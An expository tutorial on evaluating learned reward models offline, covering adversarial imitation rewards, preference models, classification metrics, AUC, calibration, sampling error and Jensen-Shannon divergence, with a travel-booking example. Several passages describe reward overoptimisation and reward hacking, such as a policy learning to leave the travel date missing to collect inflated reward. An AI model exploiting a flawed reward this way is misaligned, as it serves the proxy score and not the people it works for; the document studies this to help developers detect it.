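# Evaluating a learned reward model offline: classification metrics and the divergence between expert and negative scores

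## Reward models, expert samples and negative samples

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to behaviour in its context. The behaviour can be a single action, a written response or a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. Developers use the scores to train or select a policy, the system that chooses the actions or writes the responses. They learn the reward from data because few real tasks have a known formula for success. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a robot inserting a peg from camera images usually needs a learned reward, and that in tasks involving people, users may be unable to specify their own reward by introspection.

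A learned reward can be wrong, and a policy that trains on it will pick up the error. Before training the policy, developers can evaluate the reward offline by scoring stored examples of good and bad behaviour and measuring how well the scores separate the two.

Suppose a user asks a travel-booking assistant for a train to Cambridge but does not say when. The assistant should ask for the travel date. The user's request together with that question is an expert sample, an example of behaviour that the tester takes as good. The expert may be a person, a log of human conversations or another trained policy. If the tester keeps the request but replaces the question with an answer about a hotel, the result is a negative sample, an example that the tester takes as bad. A usable reward model should score the date question above the hotel answer. In *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, Hou, Liu and colleagues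 (2021) tested reward models for booking dialogues with similar negative samples.

### Three ways to learn a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning methods start from demonstrations alone and look for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls this problem ill-defined, since many policies can explain one set of demonstrations and many rewards can explain one policy. Adversarial methods make it tractable by turning it into classification. The best-known is GAIL, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). GAIL repeats three steps. The current policy acts in the environment, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy then changes to make its pairs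 harder to tell from the expert's.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) follows the usual convention of labelling expert pairs 1 and the learner's pairs 0, so the discriminator's output D is the probability that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon's equations assign a high D to the learner instead, so readers need to know which convention a paper uses before interpreting its scores. A formula then converts D into a reward. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives −ln(1 − D) as an example, while Fu and colleagues use log D − log(1 − D). If the discriminator returns 0.9 for the date question and 0.2 for the hotel answer, the first formula gives rewards of 2.30 and 0.22, and the second gives 2.20 and −1.39. Both formulas rank the date question higher, but only the second gives the hotel answer a negative reward.

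In adversarial training, the discriminator becomes less able to tell the policy from the expert as the policy improves, and at the optimum it returns 0.5 for every state and action. Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. In an offline test, it would fail to separate expert samples from negative ones because the training had succeeded. Their method, AIRL, builds the discriminator as D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. When D settles at 0.5, f equals the logarithm of that probability and so still ranks the actions. Hou and colleagues instead trained the discriminator to distinguish stored dialogues from artificial pairs that a generator network produced from random noise, then kept it fixed while the policy learned.

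Developers can train a success classifier on whole attempts that have been labelled as successes or failures. *PAKT* (2026), a work on robot assembly, uses one classifier per task. The classifier reads wrist-camera images, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Because the threshold is part of the reward, every error at the cut-off gives the robot a wrong reward during training. The counterpart for language models is the outcome reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this model learns from answers that are each labelled correct or incorrect, independently of the others. For the booking assistant, the label might be whether the user ended up with the right ticket.

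Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created failures from successes by changing the instruction that accompanied a video or by cutting the video short. They scored progress on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of labelling only success or failure, because policies trained on a learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse in simulated manipulation tasks than policies trained on learned progress scores.

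A preference model learns from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward model. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which in Lambert's account means minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset. If the date question scores 1.5 and the hotel answer −0.5, the difference is 2 and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the date question is 0.88. Scores of 11.5 and 9.5 would give the same prediction. Because both responses in a pair share a prompt, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the training loss,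 even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 1.5 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself, which is a problem when a tester wants to apply one threshold to all the samples.

### What developers do with the scores

The most direct use of a reward model is in reinforcement learning. The policy produces behaviour, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of behaviour that scored well. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model against a 32-billion-parameter reward model, whose "Yes" and "No" scores for helpfulness supplied a reward between 0 and 1. With PPO, a standard algorithm for this purpose, the smaller model's win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2 rose from 2.8% to 7.5%, as judged by another language model.

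Best-of-n draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For example, the assistant might draft sixteen replies to the user who wants a train and send only the top one. Developers can also use the scores to filter or weight training data, so that a later policy mostly imitates the examples that scored well. *TOPReward* (2026), which gets its scores from an existing vision-language model, weighted robot demonstrations this way. In ten trials of placing a toy car in a box, the weighted version reached a partial success score of 3, against 2 for plain imitation. With so few trials, the result illustrates this use of the scores more than it shows that it works.

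All of these uses favour high scores, so rare errors matter more than their frequency suggests. A reward model might score 99% of the assistant's replies sensibly but give the remaining 1%, all of them bad, higher scores than everything else. The chance of getting at least one of these bad replies is 15% in sixteen independent drafts and 63% in a hundred. Best-of-n would pick a bad reply every time one appeared.

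Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the name overoptimisation to the general effect of pushing a policy so far towards the learned reward that the true reward falls. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a recent case of the same divergence. Between training steps 320 and 460, one policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1808.3 to 1971.5, while its rating by a common gold judge fell from 802.8 to 501.5. The two scales have separate origins, so only the directions of change can be compared, and the paper does not claim that human readers would have noticed a decline.

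How soon the turn comes depends on the data used to train the reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measure the pressure on the policy by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In their simplified model, the divergence a developer should allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the preference data. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence (the unit used with natural logarithms), however many comparisons there were to begin with.

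Regret is the true reward that the best policy would earn minus the true reward earned by the policy optimised for the learned reward. If the best possible assistant completes 90 out of 100 bookings and the assistant trained on the learned reward completes 70, the regret is 20 bookings per hundred. Regret can be large even if performance never visibly declines during training, because a policy may settle early on mediocre behaviour.

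### The offline test

"Offline" here means that the tester scores stored samples and neither trains nor runs a policy. The word has another sense nearby. In offline reinforcement learning, as in *PrefMoE* (2026), researchers apply a reward model to a fixed store of past behaviour and then train a policy on the relabelled store. That procedure ends with a policy acting in an environment, whereas the offline test of a reward model ends with a set of scores. The test goes as follows:

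1. Collect expert samples that played no part in training the reward model. For the booking assistant these could be dialogues from a later month.
2. Obtain negative samples. The tester can collect real failures, as in *TOPReward*, which used 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts, or make corrupted negatives by altering expert samples, as with the hotel answer.
3. Run the reward model over both classes and record the scores.
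4. Compare the scores. The tester can pick a threshold, the score above which the model counts as calling a sample good, and count the samples that land on the wrong side. It is also possible to check which member of each pair scored higher, or to compare the two score distributions as wholes.

The choices in the last step can change the result. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.9 for the date question and 0.2 for the hotel answer are correct under every test. If the hotel answer had scored 0.6, it would count as an error under the thresholded test, but the pair would still count as a success under the pairwise test.

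The most obvious reason to evaluate a reward model offline is to save computation. Each sample needs one pass through the reward model, while evaluation by training a policy needs a full training run for every candidate reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) judges a learned reward by how it ranks stored trajectories, because training any policy in its environments required heavy computation and finding an optimal one was intractable. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) adds that people would like to know that a reward fails to reflect their preferences before they train a policy, and certainly before they deploy one.

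A training run is also hard to interpret. If the trained assistant keeps offering hotels to people who want trains, the reward model may score hotel offers too highly, or the reward may be sound and the learning algorithm unstable or badly configured. *STARC* (2023) and *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, by Wang, Ou and colleagues, both raise this problem with judging rewards by the policies they produce. The second paper adds that a flawed reward can also appear strong. Gleave and colleagues show how this can happen with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the error stays hidden. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B.

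The developer will eventually use a trained policy, but the offline test covers only stored samples. In the booking test, these include a question about the date and an answer about a hotel. During training, a policy may produce something found in neither the expert nor the negative samples, such as asking for the date again after the user has given it, and the reward model may give it a high score.

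The evidence on whether this gap matters in practice is mixed. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of several reward models on held-out simulated episodes, trained policies with each, and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy performance. But in simulated control tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that reward models that differed markedly in how well they fitted preferences led to policies of similar quality. *Robometer* (2026) reports that when a rival team used the RoboReward model in robot training, the model often gave the full 5 out of 5 while the robot was handling the wrong object. It remains unclear how well separation on stored samples predicts whether a reward will work as a training target.

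## What accuracy, precision, recall and F1 measure

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all come from four counts at a chosen threshold. An expert sample above the threshold is a true positive (TP), and one below it is a false negative (FN). A negative sample above the threshold is a false positive (FP), and one below it is a true negative (TN). A table of the four counts is called a confusion matrix. Suppose the developers of the booking assistant test a reward model on 5,000 expert samples and 5,000 negative samples, with these results:

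| | Score above threshold | Score below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expert samples | 4,550 (TP) | 450 (FN) |
| Negative samples | 800 (FP) | 4,200 (TN) |

The four measures are then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) = 8,750 / 10,000 = 0.875
- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 4,550 / 5,350 = 0.85
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 4,550 / 5,000 = 0.91
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.88

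Accuracy is the share of all samples that the model places on the right side of the threshold. Precision is the share of samples the model calls good that are good, and recall is the share of good samples that the model calls good. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.55.

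A reward model with low recall often gives the policy no reward for good behaviour, so the policy may learn slowly. A reward model with low precision often rewards bad behaviour, and this problem tends to grow during training because the policy repeats whatever scored well.

### An identity for classes of equal size

When a test set has as many expert samples as negative ones, precision and recall determine the accuracy. Let each class have n samples, and let f be the false-positive rate, the share of negative samples that score above the threshold. Then TP = n × recall and FP = n × f. Putting these into the formula for precision cancels the n:

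precision = recall / (recall + f)

Solving for f gives

f = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The number of correct verdicts is n × recall + n × (1 − f), out of 2n samples, so

accuracy = (1 + recall − f) / 2

In the example, f is 0.91 × 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.16, and the accuracy is (1 + 0.91 − 0.16) / 2 = 0.875, as before. A reader can use the identity to check whether the metrics in a published table are consistent, within rounding, without access to the data.

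The identity also gives the false-positive rate, which can't be determined from F1 alone. A reward model with precision 0.95 and recall 0.75 has the same F1, 0.84, as one with precision 0.75 and recall 0.95. On a balanced test set, the first has a false-positive rate of 4% and the second 32%, so the second accepts eight times as many bad samples. The first is probably the safer choice for training a policy, although it misses a quarter of the good behaviour.

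### When one class is rare

Precision depends on the share of samples that are good, unlike recall and the false-positive rate, which are each computed from one class alone. Suppose the developers now apply the same reward model and threshold to 10,000 samples from an untrained policy, of which only 500 (5%) are good. The model accepts 455 of the good samples and 1,520 of the 9,500 bad ones. Precision falls from 0.85 to 0.23 and F1 from 0.88 to 0.37. Accuracy falls only from 0.875 to 0.84, but a model that rejected every sample would have a higher accuracy, 0.95.

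For any share π of good samples, the formula is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × f)

To keep a precision of 0.85 with 5% good samples and the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 16% to about 0.8%. The calculation assumes the policy's bad outputs are as easy to reject as the negative samples in the test. If they are harder, precision will be lower still.

Good samples can also be the large majority, as in the data for *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025), where 86.86% of the answer sentences are correct. The paper presents a "thinking-supervised reward model" for answers to search queries. For each sentence of an answer, the model first judges whether the sentence agrees with the supporting documents, then reasons about whether it is correct. A sentence can agree with the documents and still be wrong, for example if it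 repeats a novel's publication date from a document when the user asked when the author wrote it.

When 86.86% of sentences are correct, a model that labels every sentence correct has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8686 and an F1 of 0.93 on the correct class. The positive class in the main results is therefore incorrect sentences. On that class, the same model has no true positives, so its F1 is zero.

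In the test split used by Ma and colleagues, 87.86% of the sentences are correct, so always answering "correct" would give an F1 of about 0.935 on the correct class. The five reward models they compared scored lower, between 0.833 and 0.929. On the incorrect class, always answering "incorrect" would give an F1 of 0.22. The simplest baseline, trained on whole-answer scores, reached 0.256, and the best version of the new model reached 0.345.

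The imbalance also affected training. When Ma and colleagues continued training their reward model by reinforcement learning, its F1 on incorrect sentences fell unless they added an extra reward for catching errors. They also used the reward model to train policies. The starting policy answered 48 of 94 difficult queries fully correctly, as judged by GPT-4.1. Training with the thinking-supervised model alone raised this to 50, training with a separate preference model alone raised it to 53, and training with both raised it to 59. A reward model with modest F1 on errors may therefore still be useful, but 94 queries is a small sample, and the gain from this model alone was only two answers.

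### Pointwise accuracy, pairwise accuracy and AUC

Accuracy computed from the confusion matrix is pointwise: it is the share of individual samples classified correctly at a given threshold. Benchmarks for preference models usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of same-context pairs in which the better sample gets the higher score. AUC pools samples from all contexts and is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sample scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half.

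AUC stands for "area under the curve". As the tester lowers the threshold, recall and the false-positive rate rise from 0 to 1. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it equals the probability just described. Computing AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and its value doesn't depend on the share of good samples.

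The three measures can differ widely. Suppose the reward model scores replies in two booking conversations. In context A, the expert sample gets 0.9 and the negative sample gets 0.7. In context B, the expert sample gets 0.4 and the negative sample gets 0.2.

Pairwise accuracy is 100%, because the expert sample scores higher in both contexts. Pointwise accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 50%, because A's negative sample scores above the threshold and B's expert sample scores below it. AUC is 75%, because the expert sample scores higher in three of the four possible expert-negative pairs. The exception is the pair of B's expert sample (0.4) and A's negative sample (0.7).

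Now add 0.5 to both scores in context B, which become 0.9 and 0.7:

| Measure | Original scores | After adding 0.5 in context B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Pointwise accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Pointwise accuracy, best threshold | 75% | 100% |
| AUC | 75% | 100% |

AUC has risen by 25 points even though the reward model has learned nothing new about which reply is better in either conversation. A low AUC can therefore mean that the model confuses good and bad replies, or only that its scores are higher in some contexts than in others.

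Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, remove much of this ambiguity by rescaling each prompt's scores before computing AUC, so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Their benchmark has 32 responses to each prompt, and a program marks each one right or wrong. The same rescaling would raise AUC to 100% in the four-score example, so two papers can report AUCs that measure different things.

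Frick and colleagues also measured pairwise accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong response. The best reward model averaged 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.79 on competition mathematics and 0.59 on graduate-level science questions. Both responses in each pair came from the same language model, which makes the wrong responses more like those a policy would produce.

Pooling contexts can also make a model look better than it is at choosing between responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average score. Both sets of scores varied mostly between prompts, so much of the agreement was about which prompts had good responses in general. Choosing the response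 GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

Ties made the judge's choices worse. Although GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt received equal scores in about two thirds of comparisons. The judge agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time when neither side had a tie, but only 55.2% of the time when unresolved ties counted as half correct. A pairwise accuracy that leaves out ties can therefore exaggerate how useful the scores are. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg instead asked the judge to compare the two responses directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and agreement, with ties still counted as half correct, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

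### When a constant added to a context matters

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt is harmless in best-of-n, because the highest-scoring response stays the same. It is also harmless when a policy writes one response to each prompt and its responses don't affect which prompts it gets, because every policy's average score then changes by the same amount.

A developer who keeps the top-scoring 30% of responses pooled from many prompts is comparing responses to different prompts, not just responses to the same one. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took the scores from six released reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This kept the ranking within each prompt the same but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. The average helpfulness of the selected responses, as rated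 by people on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the average score for a prompt had contained useful information about how good its responses were.

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models of 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in one part of the loss. One version had to match each prompt's average human rating, and another learned only the rating differences between responses to the same prompt. The second version had higher pairwise accuracy, 0.761 against 0.753, but the responses it selected were worse by 0.118 rating points. Choosing a data filter by pairwise accuracy would therefore have favored the model that selected worse responses. A preliminary comparison found no effect after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the difference matters for a policy trained on the selected data.

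In a task with many steps, the constant can change what the policy learns to do, because each reply affects the next context and the policy can seek out contexts with high scores. Suppose the reward model scores every reply 0.5 too high as long as the travel date is missing. Pairwise accuracy is unaffected, because both replies in any pair receive the extra 0.5. But a policy that talks for ten turns without obtaining the date collects 5 extra points, so it may learn to leave the date missing. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes more generally that adding an arbitrary reward can change which policy is optimal.

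One kind of addition is safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the optimal policy survives if the added reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, called the potential, is any function that assigns a number to a situation, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies rewards once for each step of delay. Developers use this method, called potential-based reward shaping, to give a policy hints along the way when the real reward comes only at the end.

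The proof sums the reward added at each step of a trajectory. Almost everything cancels because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. The total addition from s₀ to s_T is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. The policy does not affect the starting situation s₀, and the term for the final situation vanishes in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. For a task that ends, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the condition that the potential must be zero in every terminal situation. The value of every policy then changes by the same amount, the average of −Φ(s₀), as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also states. The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same.

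For the booking assistant, let γ be 1, and let Φ be 1 when the assistant knows the date and 0 otherwise, including after the booking. Obtaining the date adds 1 to the reward, and completing the booking subtracts 1. If the assistant forgets the date and asks again, it loses 1 and then regains it, so it gets no net reward from repeating this. Without the subtraction for forgetting, it could gain 1 each time it forgot the date and asked again.

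Shaping can nevertheless change the result of an offline test. Suppose that once the date is known, the original reward is 0.6 for booking the ticket and −0.1 for asking an unnecessary question. With shaping, booking scores 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4, while the question still scores −0.1 + 1 − 1 = −0.1. The question now scores higher than booking, so the shaped reward fails a pairwise test. Yet booking at once still earns more in total than asking first and then booking (−0.4 against −0.5), and the best policy is unchanged. In many-step tasks, pairwise accuracy can therefore be perfect for a harmful reward and imperfect for a harmless one.

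Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that without further assumptions about the task, any other addition of this kind may lead to a suboptimal policy. An error in a learned reward would take the form of potential-based shaping only by chance or by design. The classical guarantee also assumes that Φ stays fixed, but the signals that guide a policy often change while it trains, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

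### Choosing a threshold

Pointwise accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all depend on the threshold. Raising it never increases recall or the false-positive rate. Precision usually rises, though it can fall if most of the newly excluded samples are good.

A threshold of 0.5 is a natural choice for a classifier that outputs a probability, if both kinds of error are equally bad. It is arbitrary for a preference model, whose scores have no fixed zero. The tester can instead choose the threshold that gives the best F1 or accuracy on a separate set of samples. Choosing it on the test samples would overstate the model's performance, because the threshold would fit chance patterns in those samples.

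A threshold chosen on one dataset may keep a different share of the responses in another. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in half of the HelpSteer dataset. In the other half, the thresholds kept between 26% and 35%. In the related dataset HelpSteer2, five of the six thresholds kept between 46% and 60%. A developer who filtered HelpSteer2 with one of those five would keep far more data than planned.

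If the scores are trustworthy probabilities, the losses from the two types of error determine the threshold. Let C₁ be the loss from accepting a bad sample and C₂ the loss from rejecting a good one. For a sample with probability p of being good, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C₁ for accepting it and p × C₂ for rejecting it. Accepting has the lower expected loss when p exceeds C₁ / (C₁ + C₂). If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the threshold should be 0.8.

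These probabilities, like precision, depend on the share of good samples. Suppose that half the samples with a score of 0.5 in a balanced test set are good. If only 5% of the policy's outputs are good early in training, and the good and bad outputs otherwise resemble those in the test set, only 5% of the outputs with a score of 0.5 are good. A developer who wants outputs at the threshold to have an even chance of being good would then have to raise it from 0.5 to 0.95.

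### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the samples it gives a probability of 0.8 are good. Accuracy is a poor measure of calibration. For example, doubling all the scores of a preference model leaves its pairwise accuracy and AUC unchanged. But a score difference of 2 becomes 4, which raises the predicted probability of preference from 0.88 to 0.98, and at most one of these can match the observed frequency.

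*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) gives the two usual measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the true label y, which is 1 for a good sample and 0 for a bad one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 from the two booking contexts, read as probabilities, have squared errors of 0.01, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.04. The Brier score is the mean of these errors, 0.225, and lower is better. Predicting 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so these predictions are only slightly better than having no information.

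To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, the tester takes the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the share of samples that are good. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of samples in each bin. Suppose one bin has 600 samples with an average prediction of 0.9, of which 80% are good, and another has 400 samples with an average prediction of 0.2, of which 20% are good. ECE is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

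*Know What You Don't Know* describes weaknesses in both the Brier score and ECE. The Brier score usually stays above zero even with perfect calibration, because a sample with a true probability of 0.8 still turns out either good or bad. ECE is zero with perfect calibration, but it can also be zero for a useless model. On a balanced test set, a reward model that gave every sample 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, yet it couldn't distinguish good samples from bad ones. ECE is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of separation, such as accuracy or AUC.

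A preference model's probability applies to a pair of responses, so the result could depend on which response the tester lists first. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every comparison in both orders, with opposite labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both accuracy and calibration on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. A baseline model had an accuracy of 69.6% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7%, and the best new model had 90.9% and 5.2%. Accuracy and calibration both improved here, but the definitions allow one to improve without the other.

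Overestimates deserve particular attention because a policy in training moves towards high scores. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses a "Positive Brier" score that penalises a prediction only when it exceeds the observed success rate. In the four-score example, the two negative samples account for 0.53 of the total squared error of 0.90, almost all of it from the one scored 0.7. The ordinary Brier score would penalise an expert sample scored 0.3 by the same amount.

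Good calibration on stored samples may also not last. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that unfamiliar prompts and responses lowered a reward model's accuracy and altered its calibration, and that the model was more sensitive to changes in responses than in prompts. Training a policy changes its responses, so a tester should repeat the calibration check on new samples from the policy during training.

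### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another set of the same size would give a slightly different accuracy. If the samples are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a measured on N samples is

√(a × (1 − a) / N)

Hou and colleagues tested their dialogue reward models on 14,744 samples, half of them positive, and the best accuracy was 0.87. The standard error of that accuracy is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 14,744) = 0.0028, or about 0.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on each side, is 86.5% to 87.5%.

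The real uncertainty is larger, because several samples come from the same dialogue. If the reward model interprets an unusual request incorrectly, it may score every reply in that conversation incorrectly. Ten errors from one dialogue therefore give the tester less information than ten errors from ten dialogues. The same applies to successive moments of one robot episode. It also applies to a corrupted negative and the expert sample it came from, because they share a context.

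A standard approximation multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of samples per dialogue and ρ is the correlation between errors within a dialogue. With 15 samples per dialogue and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.55 and the standard error becomes 0.43 points, or 0.63 points if the correlation is 0.3. These values of m and ρ are illustrative, and a tester would have to estimate them from the data.

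The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula. The tester draws whole dialogues at random, with replacement, until the new set has as many dialogues as the original, then computes the measure. The tester repeats this perhaps a thousand times and uses the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. Landesberg resampled prompts, keeping all the responses to each prompt together. The method also works for F1, precision and AUC, which have no equally simple formula for the standard error.

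Small test sets need other methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that error bars for fewer than a few hundred data points should not rely on the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. For example, if a reward model judges all of 20 samples correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that its accuracy is certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 84% to 100%.

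None of these calculations accounts for randomness in training the reward model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained some of their reward models with the recorded settings, the new models agreed with the originals on only 81% to 85% of the orderings within prompts. A narrow interval around an accuracy therefore applies to only one trained model, and showing that one training method is better than another requires several runs of each.

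## What Jensen-Shannon divergence between score distributions measures

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the distribution of a reward model's scores for expert samples, P, differs from the distribution for negative samples, Q. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. Accuracy at a threshold reduces each score to a yes or a no, while the divergence compares the two classes over the whole range of scores. Hou and colleagues used it alongside accuracy, precision, recall and F1 to judge their dialogue reward models, treating it as "the larger the better". A larger value means less overlap, but a reward model with a large value can still be harmful.

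Suppose the booking assistant's reward model gives only two scores, high and low. It gives a high score to 90% of the expert samples and 10% of the negative samples. If the two classes are the same size, its accuracy is 90%.

### From Kullback-Leibler to Jensen-Shannon divergence

The starting point is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the tester sorts the scores into bins, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of expert and negative samples in bin i, then

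D(P ‖ Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) interprets KL divergence as the rate at which evidence accumulates against Q when the samples come from P. In the example, a high score is nine times as likely for an expert sample as for a negative one, and a low score is one-ninth as likely. The KL divergence is therefore 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂(1/9) = 2.54 bits per sample.

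Swapping P and Q generally changes the KL divergence. The divergence is also infinite if even one expert sample falls in a score bin with no negative samples. DeDeo and colleagues met this problem when they compared transcripts of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey that ended in guilty and not-guilty verdicts. A word that occurred in only one group would make the divergence infinite, even if its absence from the other group was an accident of sampling.

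Jeffreys divergence is the average of D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P), although Crooks (2008), in *Inequalities between the Jenson-Shannon and Jeffreys divergences*, notes that many definitions use the sum. It is symmetric but can still be infinite. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing P and Q with their mixture, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

The proof that it cannot exceed 1 bit takes two steps:

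1. Because mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2 is at least pᵢ / 2, the ratio pᵢ / mᵢ is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1.
2. D(P ‖ M) is an average of these logarithms, so it is at most 1, and the same holds for D(Q ‖ M) and for the average of the two.

The divergence reaches 1 bit only if no bin contains samples from both classes. In the example, each bin has half of M's probability. D(P ‖ M) is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531, and D(Q ‖ M) is the same by symmetry, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats.

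Some authors instead report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. As *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes, citing Endres and Schindelin, the square root is a metric. It therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The divergence doesn't satisfy this inequality. In the example, the square root is 0.729 if the divergence is in bits and 0.607 if it is in nats.

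A reader therefore needs to know the unit, whether the value is the divergence or its square root, and whether the formula includes the factor of ½. Omitting that factor doubles the divergence. With it, neither the divergence nor its square root can exceed 1, so the values of 1.39 and 3.73 in the table by Hou and colleagues must come from a different convention or calculation.

### The information a score carries about the label

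Suppose a tester picks an expert or a negative sample with equal probability and shows a colleague only its score. Before seeing the score, the colleague has 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount by which the score reduces that uncertainty, also called the mutual information between score and label. DeDeo and colleagues describe an observer who walks into a trial at random and hears one word. In that case, the divergence measures how much the word reduces the observer's uncertainty about the verdict.

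In the example, a sample with a high score has a 0.9 probability of being an expert sample. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, and it is the same after a low score. Knowing the score therefore reduces the uncertainty by 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, as before.

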